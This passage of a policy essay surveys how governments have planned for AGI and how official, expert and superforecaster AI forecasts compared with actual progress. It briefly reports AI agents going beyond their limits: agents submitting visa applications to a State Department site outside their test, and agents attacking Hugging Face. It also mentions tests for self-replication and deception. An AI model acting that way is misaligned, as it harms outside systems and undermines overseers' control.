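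On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading group of two dozen officials, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks. The phrase can mean AGI, which is how many English-language readers took it, but *tongyong* means "for general use", and Chinese writers also use the phrase for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. A month later, Beijing's city government used it in the title of a plan that was mainly about large models and the data and computing power they need. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city helped set up in 2020, uses it to mean AGI, and the institute's director doubts that language models will lead to AGI. The Politburo did not define the phrase, and the safest reading is that China's leaders had noticed ChatGPT and wanted Chinese companies to build something similar.

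Britain went furthest in 2023. In April it put £100 million into a task force on foundation models, which became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) that November. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in October that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people needn't lose sleep over it. The next week at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. The declaration used the term "frontier AI" rather than AGI.

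Funding AISI is still a way of planning for AGI, because its staff test for things that matter mainly if AI becomes very capable, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers. In early 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had run more than 30 tests in two months against red lines including self-replication and deception, according to Westminster Brief. But Britain spends more on developing AI than on controlling it. Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that reprints debates, records that ministers gave £500 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. In the same exchange Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, asked about the government's promise to consult and legislate on AGI, which it had not yet kept.

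### The call for a Manhattan Project

In May 2024, four US senators who had led months of meetings on AI asked congressional committees to define AGI and work out how likely and how dangerous it was. Six months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up in 2000 to study the risks of trade with China, skipped those questions in its 2024 report. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

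They proposed long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. They did not specify a funding amount or estimate when AGI would arrive.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI and that the first country to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commissioners' report contained nothing to support the claim about a race. The commissioners described China's large investments in AI, chips and other technologies, but they did not identify a Chinese state program to build AGI. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had said publicly that AGI was his goal, but Chinese officials at the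 time mostly wanted AI in factories, hospitals and public services.

The commission's definition of AGI was also a problem because it set two different standards. It described AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but then said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is far harder to meet and is closer to what researchers call superintelligence. The original Manhattan Project had a clear end point, a working bomb, but a program built on the commission's definition would have had two, perhaps years apart.

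A more strategic criticism came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI; and Eric Schmidt, the former chair of NSCAI. They argued that a crash program would not stay secret and that China would respond, perhaps by sabotaging the project or starting its own. Schmidt had told Americans in 2021 to embrace the competition with China, so his objection is harder to dismiss as softness toward Beijing.

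Congress did not create the AGI program that the commission proposed. The closest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) records that he described a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. The mission combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. Unlike the commission's proposal, it does not aim for AGI, which is not needed for research such as designing better batteries.

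### Von der Leyen's claim

European leaders were slower to talk about AGI, and the best-known example went badly. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials negotiating the current budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She was arguing that a seven-year budget must leave room for surprises.

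Campaigners requested the evidence for the claim under the EU's rules on access to documents. It consisted largely of public statements by the heads of AI companies and their suppliers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In November 2025 dozens of scientists asked her to retract the claim. They objected that these were marketing statements from people with a financial interest, not scientific findings, and that repeating them lent the companies the Commission's authority.

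The scientists were right about the sourcing. The Commission could have asked its own research service or the technical staff it had just hired to enforce the AI Act. Von der Leyen may also have made the claim firmer than her sources did by saying "we expect". Amodei's best-known forecast, from October 2024, was that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Her forecast is too vague to grade. "Approach" has no defined threshold, and "human reasoning" could mean anything from solving an exam problem to running a laboratory. By late 2026, a supporter could cite models doing research mathematics, and a critic the models that fell short in Hong's trial. The forecast looks less foolish now than it did to the scientists in 2025, but that doesn't improve the evidence behind it.

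Her argument did not depend on the date either. The EU had good reasons to keep its budget flexible if AI was improving quickly and nobody knew how far it would go. She could have supported that argument with published measurements of what models could do.

### Washington in 2025: silence, then a committee

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums the plan up as a call to remove regulations that hold American companies back. The plan did order some work that would be useful if AGI came, such as research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and testing of the leading models for threats to national security. The stated reasons for this work were the existing needs of the military and the economy.

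In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, two White House advisers rejected AGI as a basis for policy. David Sacks wrote that the "doomer narratives" of a rapid take-off had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had now effectively been proven wrong.

In December 2025, the US president signed a defense authorization act that ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. Section 1535 of the act, which covers fiscal year 2026, requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how soon AGI or systems close to it might arrive, how far rivals have got, and how people could keep control of such systems. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027.

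This is the strongest American step, because Congress used the term AGI, named responsible officials and set a deadline, but it costs very little. A committee of busy senior officials that meets a few times a year may delegate everything, and the Pentagon's record with NSCAI's targets is a reason for caution. The committee has published no results so far, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members take the subject seriously.

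The administration's own directives of June 2026 dealt with existing technology. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave 15 senior officials orders on AI in national security. According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), they were to adopt commercial and open-source AI faster while making sure that systems in use were "robust, steerable, controllable". These qualities are desirable both in AGI and in existing systems such as drones.

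### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. A week later, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", except where the law requires the old term.

Researchers reserve "super intelligence" for systems beyond the best human minds, but Trump's order gives the term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in a 2021 law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, 2026), so it includes spam filters.

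The order is therefore not evidence that the US government expects superhuman AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* treats it as a response to bad publicity, and cites a poll in which 73 percent of respondents said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The word "superintelligence" will appear far more often in federal documents after September 2026, but the increase will not show that officials are more concerned about it.

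MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump also told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of SI within 60 days. The deadline was 28 November. On 6 December, Giella (2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI", in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### The Accord and the Force

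Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has more substance, on the day of the renaming order. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and to make sure the models don't get into computer systems in unintended ways. Each company also agreed to have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reprints the four commitments and notes that they came without standards to audit against. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

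On 3 December officials met six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day. These targets are all still open, but they are unusually easy to check because each sets a date for a specific step, such as hiring an auditor.

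On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, who had succeeded Tulsi Gabbard as director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force has 120 days to advise the president, so its advice is due at the start of February 2027 if the count began on 4 October.

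Clayton's priority is incident reporting rather than AGI. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he says that the Force is considering making such reports mandatory and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. His example is a minor incident: during tests between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Nobody was hurt, but the department's website was not part of the test, and a rule written for this case would also cover more serious ones.

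The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its work is ordinary law enforcement under a new name. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it targets foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse American AI.

### The dialogue with China

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House announced that both leaders had accepted the new term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese state media kept writing "AI", as they had in China Daily's *Chinese,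 US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which covered the talks before the summit.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, while still competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen nine days later and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

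The most specific result is about war. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans to take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But nobody has defined "major", and a person who approves a target every 72 seconds would still count as taking part. In Xinhua's account, cited in the same article, Xi asked more generally that AI stay under human control.

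It is too early to say that either side has changed its policy. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the same trip. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* adds that the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, and that the White House had not yet published its own account of the talks. Analysts in the CNA article also doubted how much Trump could deliver after Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The incident channel is the part most worth watching, because it needs no treaty and could face its first real test at any time.

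### Capability, company leaders or China?

Measured model capabilities, company leaders' statements to officials, and fear of China could each have moved governments toward planning for AGI. All three grew at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but differences in the timing and content of the steps governments took may help.

The most likely source of Britain's 2021 sentence about AGI is the academics and nonprofits in Oxford, Cambridge and London who had been pressing the subject for years. The other explanations don't fit well, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet, British ministers weren't in a race with Beijing, and few company leaders were talking to them about AGI.

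Company leaders had more influence in 2023. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and announced the Bletchley summit two weeks later. Von der Leyen's claim is the clearest case, because records show where it came from. These leaders also have more than one motive, since a sincere warning about superhuman AI can still make a company's product sound important. Giella reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without constraint, even as Meta spends heavily to build such AI.

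Rivalry with China explains the Manhattan Project proposal almost completely and helps explain why Congress told the Pentagon's committee to study what rivals are doing, but it does not explain much else. If American officials had really believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, they probably would not have let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Rivalry seems to have led to spending on chips, data centers and faster adoption, all of which officials would have wanted even without AGI.

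Advances in AI capability are the best explanation for the government steps that gave someone real work to do. Models had been improving quickly for two years when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Trump's administration had spent a year and a half calling for fewer rules, but within three months of the attack it had an accord with a clause against models that hack by accident, and a task force on incident reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the Force's warning to the companies that it won't tolerate a failure to take responsibility. Neither China nor any executive's forecast had changed enough that summer to explain the administration's change in policy.

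Governments mostly reacted to events rather than forecasting AGI and then preparing for it. The main exception is the Pentagon's steering committee, because it deals with systems that don't exist yet.

### Officials who won't plan on AGI

Many governments have never planned for AGI, and the international summits moved away from it after Bletchley. The theme of the next large summit, in Paris in February 2025, was "action", and the theme of the one after that, in New Delhi, was "impact". US Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

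Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, made a practical version of the same argument in the Lords in February 2026. He told ministers that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, while small British AI companies needed government contracts "right here, right now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Expert opinion varies much more than that, but his point about priorities doesn't depend on the dates, because ministers have limited time and jobs, fraud and energy bills are already problems.

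Others object to the concept of AGI. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that there is no universal intelligence that could ever dominate, and that human intelligence is just one form among others. If so, AI will keep getting better at some things and not others, and there will be no single moment when AGI arrives. Current models' uneven abilities give this view some support. But a system that was very good at hacking could be dangerous even if it lacked many other human skills.

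The most common complaint is that the term "AGI" is too loose. Viscount Camrose, a former British AI minister, told the Lords in January 2026 that a shared definition of AGI was the first requirement for keeping advanced AI safe (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). Later that month Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, recommended a five-level scale from a Google DeepMind paper, which runs from AI that matches an unskilled person to AI that outperforms everyone (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)).

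| Definition | What a system must do | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence" in Trump's order | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human goals | Met decades ago |
| DeepMind, level 1 | Match an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks | Met; DeepMind's researchers thought ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
| DeepMind, level 2 | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Disputed |
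| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Probably not met |
| US-China commission, 2024 | Surpass the sharpest human minds at every task | Not met |

Definitions of AGI differ so much that two officials can agree it is coming by 2030 and expect completely different things. This harms some plans more than others. AISI can test whether a model copies itself, and a company can report a break-in, without deciding whether the model involved counts as AGI. DeepMind's scale helps by replacing one disputed threshold with several smaller ones, though somebody still has to choose the tasks used to measure them.

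Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on building superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A court would have to decide whether a company had built superintelligence, and it would need a much better definition than the one now in federal use.

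## Whether other forecasters did better in the same years

Lord Ranger took his dates for AGI from experts, as the White House had in 2016. Some errors in official forecasts may therefore have started outside government, and other people's forecasts from the same years can help show which ones did.

### Stanford's panel and the researchers' survey of 2016

A month before the White House published its first report, a panel of 17 academics and industry researchers published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100). The panel considered how AI might change a typical North American city. They expected specialized AI applications to become more common, according to Electronic Specifier's *How AI might affect urban life in 2030*. They were right, but like the White House, they pictured many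 separate narrow systems. According to a summary of the study quoted in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, they also forecast that flying drones, self-driving trucks and robots that can climb to the front door would help deliver online purchases. Drones and driverless trucks now carry goods in a few parts of the United States, and the forecast runs to 2030.

The panel was not a fully independent check on official opinion. Its members included Oren Etzioni, who polled AAAI fellows about superintelligence that year. *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, 2015) shows that Eric Horvitz, later an NSCAI commissioner, helped write the panel's instructions.

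*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger survey from the same months. Of the 1,634 authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences, 352 responded. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45, or by 2061.

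The White House's "at least decades" was therefore an ordinary expert view. In the cover letter, however, officials were more confident than the researchers. They thought general AI "very unlikely" before 2036, while a straight line between the two survey results gives about a 22 percent chance by then. The survey's definition was also harder to meet, since it included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people.

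The answers depended heavily on who was answering and how the question was worded. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50 percent date 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away, so a government that consulted mostly Americans would have been given a later date. When the survey asked a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 122 years.

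The researchers also predicted when 32 specific tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try.

| Task | Even chance by | When AI managed it | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | About 2021, with OpenAI's Codex | About 3 years too slow |
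| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023–24, with GPT-4 and its rivals | About right |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023, with GPT-4 | About 3 years too slow |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, by DeepSeek's own account | About 25 years too slow |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No clear public demonstration by late 2026 | At least 4 years too fast |

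Like the White House economists, the researchers expected AI to take longer to do intellectual work than it did. But the economists were right that dexterity would protect workers for a while, whereas the researchers expected robots to fold laundry within six years.

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out. He judged that AI could do 10 of them, against about 9 implied by the researchers' forecasts, and gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than giving every task a 50% chance. The total was about right, but the researchers were often wrong about which tasks AI would be able to do. It could do only four of the eight they had given at least a 50% chance, and six they had thought less likely than not. Text and code came faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Some of these judgments are debatable, and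 readers commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* disputed individual tasks.

### Researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, which helped run the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times. Another team ran a similar one in 2019.

| Researchers answered in | Results published | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | May 2017 | 352 | 2061 |
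| Late 2019 | June 2022 | 296 | 2060 |
| June–August 2022 | August 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| Autumn 2023 | January 2024 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who used a slightly different definition. The 2022 round, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ended a few months before ChatGPT's release. By then the date had moved by two years over a six-year period in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released, and it moved by another twelve years in a little over a year.

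This makes the British strategy of 2021 easier to excuse. Its officials overlooked GPT-3, but the model had also hardly changed the long-range expectations of most published machine-learning researchers. NSCAI at least cited the GPT-3 paper and was, if anything, ahead of the researchers.

The newest date, 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, calls for caution. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only 10 percent of the researchers invited in December 2024 answered, and that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The same respondents put the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years later. The 2042 date is also not unusually early compared with older forecasts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a median of 2040 to 2050 among experts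 they asked in 2012 and 2013, though for an easier milestone, a machine that could do most professions about as well as a typical person.

### Forecasts from the summer of 2021

In August 2021, a month before Britain published its strategy, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged a more exact test. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, describes how he commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system then solved 6.9 percent of them. These were the forecasts for 30 June 2022:

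| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had thought 90 percent likely. Only the last benchmark, which measures reliability, improved more slowly than they expected.

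The forecasters had some excuse, since Google published the winning MATH score on the last day and the prizes came to only about $80 per person for each benchmark. But a group with a good forecasting record and higher pay did little better. It gave AI only about a 25 percent chance of scoring above 50 percent on MATH by 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the first group was predicting surprisingly fast progress when it forecast that AI would solve just over half the problems by 2025.

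Forecasters who expected scaling up models to keep working came closer. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued since about 2010 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, based largely on the growth of computing power. In May 2020 the independent writer Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence that scaling would keep working. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that anticipated step-by-step reasoning by language models, training runs costing $100 million, and American restrictions on chip exports.

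So the evidence available in 2021 allowed a better forecast than officials made, but it would have been hard to know whom to believe. These forecasters are well known partly because they turned out to be right, and Legg's date could still be too early.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Other enthusiasts did badly. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said in late 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals are still short of radiologists. An official who followed his advice that year, when the White House reports came out, would have made a more harmful mistake than any in the reports.

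Dario Amodei forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later this was far from true of the software industry as a whole. Kokotajlo's group checked its *AI 2027* scenario against the events of 2025 and found that progress on what it could measure had run at about two-thirds of the forecast pace. The scenario's forecast was too fast, but it was still closer than most experts' forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

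In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He reported doing best on subjects he knew and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a field was "hot".

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2022 it asked both groups whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Despite their skill at forecasting elections and wars, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on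 this question, with a Brier score of about 0.95 against 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies expect. So far the panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent shortly after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.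 A reader replied that the advance was smaller than it looked, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had between them already solved three.

The panel's next survey on time horizons had the same problem, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts did not expect a horizon of 8 hours until 2030. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, it would rise from 3.1 hours to 8 in six to ten months.

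None of this shows that the panel's date for AGI is wrong. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters said 2047. Together, the expert figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, since one system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. A model can pass many benchmarks without coming close to that. Answers are very different under a looser definition. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

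Even people who follow the measurements closely have been too cautious lately. Ajeya Cotra of METR made forecasts for 2026 in January. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March her figure for software time horizons looked clearly too low.

### What was peculiar to governments

Researchers and paid forecasters shared most of governments' errors about capability, including expecting progress in language and mathematics to take longer than it did. Official work might still have added errors of its own in several ways.

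Of the possible explanations for the error, the comparison best supports reliance on expert consensus. The White House committee adopted the experts' view, which the surveys show barely changed until after ChatGPT. Officials who consulted widely and reported faithfully would have been wrong too. The committee also made the problem worse by putting the range of opinion in a footnote. A fairer summary in 2016 would have given the late median alongside the 10 percent chance by 2025.

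Slow publication explains only part of how the government forecasts fared. The Government Office for Science was slow, taking 15 months to release its first AI scenarios, but AI Impacts took 21 months over its latest survey and the 2019 survey took about two and a half years. The White House published within about three months of its last workshop. Delay also can't account for the British strategy, whose drafters had more than a year to take GPT-3 into account. Delay does more damage now than it did then, because models are improving quickly. If the length of tasks they can handle doubles every four to seven months, it grows 8- to 38-fold in 21 months.

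Most of the official forecasts that missed were too slow, whereas advisers with a commercial stake in the technology would be expected to push forecasts toward earlier dates. Von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning fits that expectation, but NSCAI said little about language models even though it had commissioners from Microsoft and Google. Commercial interest may well have affected what the commission wanted the government to buy, but there is no sign in this comparison that it made the capability forecasts too slow. An official who had discounted everything the companies said after 2021 would often have been less accurate.

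Whether drafting by committee did any harm is conjecture. Departments could have removed every number that somebody might object to, and NSCAI mentioned GPT-3 in a supporting chapter rather than the executive summary. But Stanford's panel was also a committee, and NCSC's analysts published probabilities despite working inside a large bureaucracy. Comparing successive drafts would show whether early versions contained sharper forecasts that later ones lost, but governments rarely release drafts.

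Governments differ most clearly from the best outside forecasters in not scoring their forecasts afterward. The White House never published the updates to its milestones that its own committee had recommended, and the National Intelligence Council issued each edition of *Global Trends* without systematically scoring the last one. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, grades its predictions every year and found that they had been wrong more often about timing than direction. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the US-China trade war. The report marked this as a miss in 2019, but the prediction had come true by 2022.

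There is some evidence that scoring past forecasts improves later ones. After seeing how far off the 2021 forecasts were, Steinhardt made his own for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. But this evidence comes from one careful forecaster and two questions, and he had also had another year to watch the models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts kept underestimating benchmark scores even after the institute had published their earlier errors. It is reasonable to think regular scoring would have improved official forecasts, but nobody has shown this, and no government has yet kept the records needed to show it.
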